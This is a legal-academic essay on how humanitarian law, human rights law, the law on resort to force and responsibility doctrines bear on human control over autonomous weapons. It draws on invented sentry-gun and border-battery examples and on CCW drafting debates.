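In the second situation, a crowd throws rocks at soldiers while fighters hidden in it shoot at them. Nearly all the experts agreed that both standards would apply at once, to different people. Soldiers could attack the fighters under the targeting rules, but could use force against the rioters only under police standards. Some experts doubted that soldiers could manage this. One suggestion was to use escalation of force against everyone: a warning, then a show of force, then less-lethal weapons, and lethal fire only as a last resort.

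Occupation raises the same problem for longer, because an occupying army has to keep order among civilians while it may also be fighting an armed group. At an earlier ICRC meeting on occupation, most experts accepted the degree of control as a guide, with firmer control over the area and the operation strengthening the case for police standards. The experts in 2012 were more sceptical. Control can be hard to assess, since soldiers may control the house where a fighter is sleeping but not the village around it. One expert objected that such factors are more useful to judges reviewing events afterwards than to soldiers who must decide in seconds.

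At a checkpoint, the difficulty is usually in establishing the facts. A car may approach at high speed and ignore an order to stop. If the soldiers know that the driver is a fighter, they may attack him. If they know he is a civilian taking no part in hostilities, police standards apply. If they do not know which he is, the experts broadly agreed that they must escalate gradually, but disagreed about which body of law requires this.

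With autonomous weapons, doubt is likely to be normal, because a sensor can measure a car's speed but not its driver's allegiance. In cases of doubt, the choice between the two bodies of law matters less than one might expect, because under either, somebody has to make sure that the driver receives a warning, has time to obey it, and has a chance to show that he did not understand it.

### How a machine can affect which law governs

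Brehm argues that delegating the use of force to a machine can itself affect which law applies. The tests that lawyers use to choose between the two frameworks depend partly on human intent and control, and autonomy reduces human involvement in both.

Suppose a state installs an autonomous gun on its border in peacetime to stop illegal crossings, and the gun kills several of a neighbouring state's border guards. Most scholars think that even brief hostilities between two states create an armed conflict. But on one view, which the ICRC shares, the force must also express a state's intention to engage in hostilities, so a mistake is not enough. Brehm concludes that the gun cannot start an armed conflict on its own. The targeting rules do not apply, so the state cannot defend the killings by saying the guards were combatants. But Brehm accepts that the neighbouring state may reasonably presume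 the attack was deliberate, which creates a real risk of escalation.

Even during a war, the targeting rules govern force only if its purpose is to support one party to the conflict against another, a link that lawyers call the "belligerent nexus". Brehm presumes that this link exists for every shot a gun fires after its crew activates it to fight the enemy, but not if the crew installed it to keep intruders out of a power plant, even if there is fighting nearby. The crew's purpose therefore helps determine which law governs shots that nobody individually ordered.

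Control over the surroundings also matters. Brehm follows the ICRC's view that the military need to kill diminishes as a party gains control of a situation. She argues that if an autonomous weapon gives a state enough control over people to make a graduated, police-style use of force possible, the state may no longer operate the weapon under the targeting rules. A state with better surveillance could therefore be subject to stricter law. This part of the argument is more contestable because most of the experts in 2012 did not treat control as decisive.

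Brehm therefore concludes that people must keep enough control to determine in time which law governs the force, and to adapt the operation when a different law begins to apply. This task is distinct from supervising the attack. An officer who checks every ten minutes that a gun is hitting only fighters may be supervising the attack well but still fail to notice that the fighting has ended.

In the Korean demilitarised zone, such a change could easily escape notice, because a defector walking south would look much like an infiltrator on a thermal camera. North Korean defectors have occasionally crossed the zone, including a soldier in 2015, and so has at least one South Korean civilian. These crossings weaken the argument, made by supporters of sentry guns, that the zone is an ideal location for them because anyone who enters can be presumed to be a combatant.

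The problem also arises within humanitarian law, in the treatment of prisoners of war. Once soldiers have captured an enemy combatant, the Third Geneva Convention allows guards to use weapons against him only as an extreme measure and after warnings, even if he is escaping. The ICRC's 1960 commentary on the Convention says that "[f]ire may not be opened automatically", even when a prisoner has crossed the line beyond which guards may shoot. The commentary was presumably written with human guards in mind, but Brehm reasonably concludes that an autonomous gun that fired at every escaping prisoner would be unlawful.

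Alex Leveringhaus and Gilles Giacca, in a policy paper that Brehm discusses, mention some ways to avoid the problem. An army could program its weapons to follow human rights law at all times, assuming it is the stricter of the two. It could deploy them only where one body of law clearly applies, or only in hostilities. Brehm replies that human rights law is not stricter in every respect. It allows lethal force against anyone when absolutely necessary, whereas humanitarian law prohibits direct attacks on some categories of people without exception. Restricting where the weapons operate does not solve the problem either, because someone still has to notice when the situation changes.

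### Human rights law as the more specific law

Lawyers who apply *lex specialis* to war usually treat humanitarian law as more specific than human rights law. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that human rights law could be the more specific of the two on human control.

Shany and Shereshevsky assume, for the sake of argument, that machines could follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions at least as well as soldiers do. The ordinary targeting rules would then provide little basis for requiring human control. A more general source is the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases treaties don't cover. Shany and Shereshevsky think the clause offers some support but consider it risky to rely on. If humanitarian lawyers can derive new duties from the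 principle of humanity, military lawyers may derive new permissions from the equally general principle of military necessity, for example to attack an armed group's financial assets.

Human rights law seems a firmer basis to them because it protects human dignity more broadly. They draw on Heyns's view that the right to life includes a right to a dignified life, and add their own argument about a soldier's freedom to hold fire.

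Some scholars treat human rights law as the *lex specialis*, or more specific law, on privacy and data protection even during armed conflict, because humanitarian law barely addresses those subjects. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human control over weapons is similar, since the drafters of the main humanitarian treaties did not anticipate the issue. If human rights law requires human control and humanitarian law neither requires nor rejects it, the two do not conflict, and an army can comply with both.

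Under this argument, humanitarian law would still govern whom an army may kill, so a soldier asleep in his barracks would remain a lawful target. Human rights law would govern whether a human must make the decision to kill, in war as well as in policing. The same requirement of human control could then apply in both settings, even though the rules on killing differ.

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. Courts and other bodies have almost never applied human rights law to the core of targeting decisions, and states may not accept that these bodies should. General Comment 36, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted while Shany was a member, left the matter open. The right to life is also not absolute, so a state might justify using autonomous weapons by showing that they comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

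The appeal to humanitarian law's silence is also open to challenge. In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found no rule that makes the legality of a weapon depend on specific authorisation. A government could argue that humanitarian law therefore permits autonomous weapons as long as they comply with existing rules. If that is right, human rights law would conflict with humanitarian law by forbidding these weapons, and the usual order of priority would favour humanitarian law.

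Humanitarian law has almost no rules on personal data, but it has many on how people must plan, check and call off attacks, and Brehm and others derive a duty of continuing control from them. The comparison with privacy is therefore fairly convincing on dignity, which the targeting rules do not address, but much less convincing on what a commander must know or when someone must be able to abort an attack.

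Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer a new rule of humanitarian law that expressly required meaningful human control. They turn to human rights law partly because they do not expect states to agree on such a rule soon.

### An invented example: one set of guns under different laws

In this invented example, a European army guards a base with six autonomous guns. Thermal cameras detect anyone within 500 metres of the fence and alert the single operator on duty in a control room. Each gun has a loudspeaker, a tear-gas launcher and a machine gun. The operator can keep the guns locked until she releases them, or let them select targets by themselves within a sector she chooses.

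If a man climbs the fence in peacetime, human rights law governs the response. Trespassing does not threaten anyone's life, so the operator can challenge him over the loudspeaker and send a patrol, but she may not let a gun shoot him. If he points a pistol at a guard, lethal force may become necessary, and she has to make that judgement at that moment.

Two years later, the army has occupied part of a neighbouring country and installed the guns at a base there. Two hundred residents gather at the gate and throw stones and petrol bombs. According to Gaggioli, even very violent rioting does not generally count as taking a direct part in hostilities, so police standards still apply. The operator may use tear gas if it is necessary and proportionate, but lethal force only as a last resort, for instance against someone about to throw a petrol bomb into an occupied guard post.

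Later, during an armed conflict, an organised armed group assaults the base with rifles and mortars across open ground. The operator may now treat the attackers as targets because they belong to the group. If she has good reason to believe that there are no civilians in the sector the guns cover, she can release the guns to fire there for a limited time.

The table compares the three cases, using Brehm's standards for when a human must decide. These are her reading of the law, and other lawyers would accept less demanding ones.

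| | Trespasser in peacetime | Violent crowd under occupation | Assault by an organised armed group in an armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be fired on with lethal force | Only a person who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, as a last resort | The same for rioters; any fighters in the crowd come under the targeting rules | Fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, but nobody who has surrendered or is out of action through wounds |
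| When a human must decide | At each use of force | At each use of force against a rioter, and before treating anyone as a fighter | Before releasing the guns for a limited area and time, and then continuously or at frequent intervals |
| What warning is owed | A clear warning and time to obey, unless the delay would risk lives | Warnings, followed by graduated force | None to the fighters; effective advance warning to civilians whom the attack may affect, if circumstances permit |
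| How force can be stopped | The guns stay locked unless the operator releases a shot, and she stops when the threat ends | The same, with a command that locks every gun at the gate | The operator can suspend the attack, and must do so if a target proves unlawful or the expected civilian harm becomes excessive |
| What must be recorded and investigated | The video, the warnings and the operator's reasons; an effective investigation of any death | The same, plus the grounds for treating anyone as a fighter | Enough to show who released the guns, where and on what information; an investigation of suspected war crimes, and of other deaths where human rights law requires it |

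Even the choice of ammunition depends on the governing law. As Gaggioli's report points out, police may use tear gas and expanding bullets, but both are prohibited in the conduct of hostilities. If the operator has loaded the launchers for the riot, she cannot lawfully use them against the armed group.

Keeping records should be easier with remote-controlled guns than on a foot patrol, because the cameras run all the time. Brehm mentions reports that Israeli control centres constantly record the area such guns cover along the Gaza border. She argues that states with this technology should face higher expectations. An army with film of a shooting could hardly claim that it couldn't establish what happened.

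The assault could also be harder to classify than the table suggests. On the majority view, an internal armed conflict exists only once the violence reaches a certain intensity and the group is sufficiently organised. If this is the group's first attack, human rights law may still govern. The classification makes little difference while the attackers are shooting, because police may also use lethal force to save lives, but it matters once the attackers flee. Under the targeting rules, fleeing fighters remain lawful targets unless they surrender, whereas human rights law requires the operator to stop the guns unless the attackers still pose an imminent threat to someone. The cameras show armed people moving away from the fence in both cases, so the operator needs to know in advance how her government has classified the violence.

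The different standards also affect how many operators the base needs. A simple check is to multiply the number of alerts by the seconds each one takes and compare the result with the time available. The figures below are also invented. The peacetime case assumes a busy afternoon when walkers and maintenance crews keep setting off the sensors.

| | Alerts | Seconds available to one operator per alert | Seconds needed per alert | Operators needed |
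|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 60 in an hour | 60 | 90 | 2 |
| Crowd | 30 in ten minutes | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Assault | 60 in ten minutes | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The operator has the least time per alert during the assault, but it is the only case she can handle alone. She already knows that an armed group is attacking, so for each alert she only has to look for a surrender, a wounded fighter or a civilian. In peacetime she has to find out what each person is doing, warn them and see how they respond. At 90 seconds per alert, sixty alerts in an hour would take her 90 minutes. An army that based its staffing on the assault would therefore have too few operators for an ordinary peacetime afternoon.

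The result for the assault also depends on no civilians being present. Suppose ten of the sixty alerts are villagers running from the mortar fire, and each of those ten takes 90 seconds to assess. Assessing all sixty alerts then takes 10 × 90 + 50 × 8 = 1,300 seconds, more than twice the 600 available.

When the operator falls behind and an alert goes unanswered, guns set to stay locked may let an intruder in, while guns set to fire may kill a villager. Under human rights law, only the locked setting is acceptable. During the assault, a commander might lawfully let the guns fire on unanswered alerts for a short time and in a small area, but somebody then has to change the setting back before the villagers return to their fields.

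## Control in the law on going to war and in the law of responsibility

The targeting rules and the right to life both apply to particular uses of force, so a lawyer can identify the attack or shot that somebody must control. The law on resort to force governs the earlier and larger decision whether to use force at all, and the law of responsibility applies only afterwards. The thing being controlled is different in each of these fields, and the law of responsibility already has several technical definitions of "control".

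### A battery that returns fire

Suppose a state places an automated battery on a tense border. A rocket crosses the border and will land in forty seconds. Radar tracks it, and software calculates its launch and impact points. One launcher fires an interceptor, which destroys the rocket. A second fires a shell at the launch site, 15 kilometres inside the neighbouring country. The defence minister hears about both shots ten minutes later.

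Interceptors raise few legal problems. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, calls the legality of systems such as Israel's Iron Dome "indisputable" because they react to an attack already under way.

The shell is harder to justify. Self-defence requires an "armed attack", which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) distinguished from lesser uses of force by its scale and effects. A single stray rocket from a military exercise might not qualify. Force must also be necessary, so a state may not use it if protest or negotiation could reasonably be expected to work. It must be proportionate to the aim of stopping the attack. If this was the only rocket and the interceptor has already destroyed it, there may be no attack left to stop, and the shell would look like a reprisal, which the law prohibits.

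Radar can track a rocket's path, but it cannot show whether a neighbouring state's army, an armed group or a careless gun crew fired it, or whether a phone call would prevent another launch.

### Control over the decision to fight

In this setting, human control would presumably mean that officials with the authority to commit the state know about the attack and the alternatives, decide whether to fight, and can end the operation. This differs from control over an attack. Even if the battery's commander had checked that no civilians live near the launch site and kept a video link to the shell, the government would not have decided to use force against its neighbour. A prime minister who goes to war after a week of deliberation has controlled that decision, even if she never hears about a particular strike.

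Approval of one kind of control therefore does not imply approval of the other. That alone does not give "control" two meanings. A helmsman can steer a ship well while the owner alone decides where it sails, and "control" may mean much the same for both, even though they control different things.

The two decisions also differ in scale. Humanitarian law tests the proportionality of each attack, but Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that self-defence requires assessing the response as a whole. In 1988 a mine severely damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf but killed nobody. The United States responded with an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. American forces also attacked Iranian oil platforms that day, and the ICJ refused to assess those attacks separately from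 the whole operation, which it found disproportionate. A battery could correctly match each shell to a rocket and still, over a month, draw its government into a campaign that no official would have approved.

Kleczkowska and Roscini disagree about how much control people need over a weapon after activating it. For Kleczkowska, legality depends mainly on how people program the weapon and whether they activate it in the right circumstances, and later supervision can hardly repair a bad decision at either stage. For Roscini, force must remain necessary and proportionate for as long as it lasts, which implies that a good decision can become outdated. If a machine may start the response, a person must be able to interrupt it when an error comes to light, when peaceful means become feasible, or when the UN Security Council takes effective measures, which suspend the right of self-defence.

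Kleczkowska's view suits an interceptor that flies for twenty seconds. Roscini's is more convincing for return fire that could continue for hours, because the reason to stop may be a UN Security Council vote, which sensors at the border could not detect.

Leaders might instead decide in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to choose. Officials would work through a fast system's decisions in slowed-down simulations, then authorise its actions under set conditions. Ministers could, for example, allow the battery to return fire only after three rockets from the same site within an hour. This would give them real influence over the battery, but they could not know in advance whether the neighbouring government would offer that morning to arrest those responsible.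 The medical comparison is also imperfect, because ministers would be accepting risks to people across the border rather than to themselves.

### Whether the law requires a human decision at all

Katie Johnston argues in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), an International Law Studies symposium volume, that how or why a state decides to use force does not matter under the law on resort to force. Whether a use of force amounts to an armed attack depends on its gravity, not on whether a person or a machine started it or whether either was mistaken.

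The ICJ's case law gives this view some support beyond the definition of an armed attack. The Court has called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which suggests that judges would examine whether force was necessary regardless of who or what had decided that it was. On this reading, a state would not break any rule merely by leaving the decision to a machine, as long as the decision was correct.

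Roscini's case for human control then depends largely on doubt that a machine would be right. Roscini shares the concern in Deeks, Lubell and Murray's *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018) that necessity and proportionality are too contested to turn into decision trees. States have also suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and these differed so much that they make poor training data. Better software might weaken the first objection, but it could not increase the number of past attacks available for training.

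Governments might also use software predictions to justify striking first. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, although this remains disputed. If software forecast a 90 per cent chance that a neighbour would invade within two years, a government might claim a right to strike now. Roscini objects that the invasion would not be certain and that two years would leave plenty of time to try peaceful means. A forecast would at least have to include its grounds, or the official who approved the strike would have little basis for judging the forecast. Kleczkowska would rule out any use of autonomous weapons in anticipatory strikes.

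The moral tradition of just war is more demanding than international law about who decides to go to war. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) considers whether weapons that start hostilities without oversight could satisfy the tradition's criteria, which include legitimate authority and last resort. International law has no detailed counterpart to the requirement of legitimate authority, and leaves each state's constitution to determine whether a president, a cabinet or a parliament may take the country to war.

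### Force that nobody intended

If no official chose to fire the shell, the government might argue that it never "used force" in the sense the Charter prohibits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) reports that most specialists think a breach requires intent, and distinguishes three versions of this view, in which the state must intend to hit the particular target, to use force against the particular state, or to use force against someone. Buchan rejects all three and argues that a state breaches the prohibition by causing the harm, whatever it intended.

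The table applies these views to three errors by the battery, assuming that self-defence does not excuse them.

| Error | Intent to hit that target | Intent against that state | Intent to use force | Buchan's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shell misses the launch site and hits a farm in the same country | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach, if foreseeable |
| The shell lands in a third country | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach, if foreseeable |
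| A technical fault fires the shell when there was no rocket | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach, if foreseeable |

The condition in the last column comes from Buchan's test of causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened but for the state's conduct and that a reasonable state could have foreseen it in the ordinary course of events.

The evidence from past disputes is mixed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. China called this a breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", but did not expressly invoke the ban on force. Those who require hostile intent think this omission supports them, while Buchan relies on China's wording. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter jet. Iran argued that even a genuine mistake would have been grossly negligent,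 which suggests that fault might matter. Buchan has better evidence in recent statements by Australia and New Zealand that the "intended or reasonably expected" effects of a cyber operation count when deciding whether it was a use of force.

Buchan also argues on practical grounds that if a breach required intent, a state could escape responsibility for the accidents that autonomous weapons make more likely. Brehm has a similar worry about human rights duties abroad.

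Even if Buchan is right, the government could still plead mistaken self-defence, which some scholars would excuse if the mistake was honest and reasonable. But a machine cannot hold an honest belief, so a court would presumably have to examine what the officials believed about the machine and how thoroughly they had tested it before switching it on.

### Tests of control over people

Lawyers settled several meanings of "control" long before the debate over autonomous weapons. The first comes from the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua sought to hold it responsible for the contras' violations of humanitarian law. The Court held that Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the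 violations took place. Even a decisive American part in selecting the contras' targets and planning their operations was not enough.

The appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which would make the conflict international and mean that more of the Geneva Conventions applied. It held that an organised armed group acts on behalf of a state if the state has overall control of it. The ICJ declined in 2007 to use this test for state responsibility, because it would make states responsible for too much, but accepted that it might be suitable for classifying conflicts.

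The remaining tests come from the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Article 28 makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control, and article 8 *bis* limits the crime of aggression to people who can control or direct what a state does.

| Test | Who controls | Whom or what they control | What a court must find | Consequence |
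|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control (*Nicaragua*, 1986) | A state | An armed group in a particular operation | The state had effective control of the operation in which the violations occurred | The group's violations count as the state's own |
| Overall control (*Tadić*, 1999) | A state | An organised armed group as a whole | The state supported the group and also helped to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions; specific orders are unnecessary | The conflict is international |
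| Effective command or authority and control (article 28) | A military commander | The forces under that commander | The commander knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them | The commander is criminally responsible for the subordinates' crimes |
| Control over state action (article 8 *bis*) | A political or military leader | The political or military action of a state | The leader was in a position effectively to control or direct that action | The leader can be guilty of aggression |

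Human rights courts also use "effective control" for a state's hold over territory abroad.

### Why the tests do not fit a machine

All four tests concern power over people or institutions that can act independently. The contras could refuse American advice, so the Court had to decide when their acts were attributable to the United States. A drone that soldiers launch raises no such question because, as Buchan notes, what a state's armed forces do, including deploying an AI system, is "automatically attributable" to the state, even if they exceed their orders. Applying the *Nicaragua* test to the drone would only let the state disown any strike that the drone carried out unpredictably.

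The thresholds would also give odd results if applied to weapons. Someone who selects the targets and plans the operation has most of what campaigners in the autonomous weapons debate mean by control, yet in *Nicaragua* this was not enough to attribute the contras' violations to the United States. The *Tadić* test, by contrast, would be too permissive. A state can have overall control of a group that chooses its own operations, so the same standard for weapons would allow a machine to choose every target as long as the army had equipped it and helped to plan its campaign.

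Article 28 comes closest to the idea of meaningful human control because it combines the power to intervene with a duty to know what is happening. But it applies when subordinates commit crimes, and a machine cannot commit one. A commander also cannot discipline a drone or report it to a prosecutor. The commander could be responsible for crimes committed by the soldiers who operate the drone, but an operator who reasonably trusted the machine and had no criminal intent may not have committed one.

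In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules on accomplices to prevent such gaps. Their case study is the war in Gaza, where Israel used software to recommend targets. In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes a presumption that would shift the burden of proof to superiors, because opaque software can make their fault hard to prove. This would help when the evidence is in an army's own files. But article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from any reversal of the burden of proof, so the International Criminal Court probably could not adopt the presumption without an amendment to the statute.

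### What intent adds

International criminal law assumes human agents capable of "intent, knowledge, and control", as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) puts it. Under article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. They must mean to engage in the conduct, and must either mean to cause its consequence or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

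Intent and control can each exist without the other. An officer who fires a precise, fully controlled missile at a hospital, honestly believing it to be a barracks, has not intentionally attacked a hospital. But it is a war crime for an officer to release a weapon that nobody can steer or recall into a town, meaning to kill its residents, even though the officer has very little control over whom it kills. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) therefore treats the mental element separately from the problem of identifying who is responsible.

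Between these extremes are officers who know that a system makes mistakes but not when. Roscini reports that Lavender, an Israeli program that identified men as suspected militants, was apparently wrong in 10 per cent of cases during testing. Suppose an officer approves fifty of such a program's recommendations without checking them, and that its errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one error is

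1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

The officer can say that the target of each strike was probably a militant, while being almost certain that at least one of the fifty was not. Whether this counts as knowledge under article 30 may depend on whether the court considers the strikes one by one or together, much as the proportionality of an attack depends on where the attack begins and ends. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read article 30 more strictly.

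### The legally required level of human control

The 2018 ESIL post by the international lawyer Thompson Chengeta proposes setting human control at the level the law requires of each actor, which would also connect control with responsibility. Chengeta had already written on the subject in *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (2017), and credits ICRAC with the question of what level is required.

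At that year's UN meeting on autonomous weapons, some delegations asked whether human control could be the sum of what everyone contributes, from programmers to commanders. Others feared that this would dilute responsibility. Under a cumulative standard, years of careful testing might make up for an operator who never looks at the screen. Chengeta rejects such a standard because each actor must meet their own legal obligations.

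Chengeta bases everyone else's duties on the operator's. If the law requires the operator to make every targeting decision, Chengeta reasons, the programmer has a legal duty not to build a weapon that can make those decisions.

The first half of this proposal is more persuasive than the second. A programmer cannot judge whether a suspect is reaching for a gun, and an operator cannot inspect the training data, so it makes sense to give them different tasks. But an operator's duty does not automatically limit how a weapon may be designed. An operator who always selects the Brimstone missile's targets by laser makes every targeting decision, even if the missile could also find targets by itself. A civilian programmer may also have no direct duty under the targeting rules, although states must review the legality of new weapons and can impose requirements on manufacturers.

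By this yardstick, the level of human control required over the same weapon depends on which law governs its operator. If human rights law requires a police officer to decide on each shot and humanitarian law allows a soldier to approve an attack as a whole, the designer could build one weapon that meets the stricter standard, or make a police version with fewer functions. On this account, the purpose of control is to keep a human being responsible for the use of force, whichever law applies.

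Chengeta argues that the operator's control must reflect the operator's intention, so the machine must depend on human input in real time. But intention does not always require real-time input. Someone who sets a time bomb in a market intends the deaths, although the bomb needs no further input. An operator's intention is unclear when the operator does not know what the weapon will do. Real-time control is one remedy for that, and limiting the weapon to a short flight over a well-known target may be another.

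### Responsibility without close control

A further objection is that people and states are often held responsible for things they did not closely control. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) argues that autonomous weapons raise no unique issues in the law of state responsibility. If an army's drone unlawfully kills civilians, the state is responsible because its forces used the drone, and the victims' government does not have to prove that any particular officer controlled the strike.

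The state might plead *force majeure*, an excuse for unforeseen events "beyond the control of the State" that make it materially impossible to comply with the law. But the excuse fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk. A government that deploys a weapon knowing it may behave unpredictably has arguably done both.

States could go further and accept strict liability, under which whoever causes certain kinds of harm must pay for it even if they were not at fault. They have done so for space objects that cause damage on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, though nobody could have steered the falling debris. Crootof and others have proposed a similar rule for serious violations of humanitarian law, but states have not adopted one.

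These examples show that someone can be responsible without close control. Control is still needed, because compensation comes after the harm, whereas the duties to verify a target or call off an attack exist to prevent it. A state that paid promptly for every civilian its drones killed would still break the law if its commanders never checked what they were attacking. Strict liability is also a poor basis for punishment. Scharf and Bazzy reject it in favour of adapting existing criminal doctrines, and Cho's presumption is also meant to keep guilt tied to fault.

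On Buchan's view, the state would owe reparation if the battery's return fire killed villagers in a third country and the state could have foreseen such an error, even if no official knew that the battery had fired. To imprison the minister who authorised the battery, a prosecutor would have to prove much more about what the minister knew and intended. Under Chengeta's approach, investigators would also ask what the law required of the programmer, the commander and the operator, one of whom might have failed in that duty without committing a crime.

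## What states have written about control, and under which law

Chengeta would derive the required level of control from the law that binds each actor. Diplomats who want to write such a rule must first agree which bodies of law it refers to. They have done most of their drafting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose scope already largely determines the answer.

### A convention for armed conflict

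The CCW applies to the armed conflicts and occupations that the Geneva Conventions cover. In 1980 that mostly meant wars between states. A 2001 amendment added internal armed conflicts but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". The convention therefore does not cover a police robot used against demonstrators or an automatic gun on a peaceful border.

States set the same limit on their expert group, whose mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention" (United Nations, 2025). The 2001 amendment lets later protocols modify their own scope, so states could in principle write one that covered law enforcement. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection would block such a protocol.

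The CCW's scope also does not match the division between the two bodies of law. When residents throw stones at soldiers in an occupied town, the CCW applies because there is an occupation, but police standards govern the force the soldiers may use in response. A CCW rule on control could therefore bind soldiers in a situation it suits poorly.

The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft from the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025), shows this poor fit. It lists measures for keeping control, such as limits on duration, area and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A police force could take all of these measures by setting a gun to guard one warehouse for one night, allowing it a single engagement and keeping an off switch, and the gun could still kill an unarmed burglar. The draft also calls for a human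 to assess the legal obligations involved. That would prevent the killing, but only if those obligations include the right to life.

### Whether a new text should name human rights law

Heyns warned of a protection gap if states regulated autonomous weapons for war and neglected policing. Human rights law binds the police whatever the CCW's members agree, but police forces would lack the specific written rules that armies would have on what to limit, check and be able to switch off. They would have to rely on the general tests of necessity and proportionality, and might not learn how these apply to a machine until a court ruled on a death.

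Bonnie Docherty argued for a broader text in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the experts on 1 September. Docherty welcomed the draft's reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law) because it acknowledged that other bodies of law matter. Human Rights Watch also wanted the text to refer expressly to human rights law, but was willing to leave that for treaty negotiations. During the same session, Stop Killer Robots held an event called "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

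The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records a disagreement over whether the text should refer to humanitarian law alone or to international law more widely. Bangladesh wanted the wider reference because human rights law, state responsibility and the law on resort to force might also apply to a given use of autonomous weapons. Ukraine pointed out that Additional Protocol I of 1977 already requires states to review new weapons against all the international law that applies to them. Israel wanted to refer only to humanitarian law and warned that a wider reference risked "importing obligations from other legal regimes".

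Israel's worry has some basis, because if a CCW text applied the police test of absolute necessity to battle, soldiers could no longer attack an enemy asleep in his barracks. But a reference to *applicable* law cannot have that effect. As Norway and Portugal both pointed out, it adds no obligation that a state does not already have.

The United States proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict" as a compromise. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told delegates that he had brought the clause on governing law into line with the CCW's preamble, which contains nearly the same phrase, according to a further transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The experts adopted their report the next day. The chair later told diplomats preparing the Review Conference that the report's control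 requirement was a means of ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

This wording leaves out peacetime policing, and states can read it as including or excluding human rights law during a war. Norway understood the American phrase to cover human rights law so far as that law applies in armed conflict. Israel was also open to the phrase, although it has long denied that its human rights treaties apply in occupied territory. Suppose each had an autonomous gun facing the stone-throwers in the occupied town. Norway's reading would require an operator to judge whether force against each rioter was necessary. Under Israel's reading, the operator might look only to humanitarian law, which protects the rioters from attack but has few rules on when soldiers may use graduated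 force against them.

### The Red Cross's proposed ban

The ICRC takes a different approach to autonomous weapons in policing. Its August 2026 working paper asked states to ban the development and use of any lethal autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. One of the ICRC's reasons is that such weapons, once they exist, are likely to spread from armies to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

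A government might try to avoid the ban by developing a gun solely for its police. The experts' description of these weapons would make that harder. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said that whether a system fits the description depends on its capabilities, regardless of what its designers intended. But if the ban were in a CCW protocol with the usual scope, the government could still argue that the convention does not cover police equipment.

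The ICRC asked states to restore a restriction from earlier drafts that limited weapons aimed at objects to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

The ICRC also told the experts that, in its view, humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It regards this as existing law. This position is less demanding than the phrase "meaningful human control" might suggest. It suits attacks better than policing, because an officer can foresee exactly what a bullet will do to a burglar and still have no right to fire it.

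### The wording of the main formulas

Campaigners have been flexible about terminology. In comments on an earlier draft, Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated "meaningful human control" and the CCW's "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" as equivalent. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treated the choice of term as less important than how states characterise it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Article 36 has also called such phrases an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific rules to give it substance. If so, the phrase "meaningful human control" does not itself specify whether control varies with the context or with the law.

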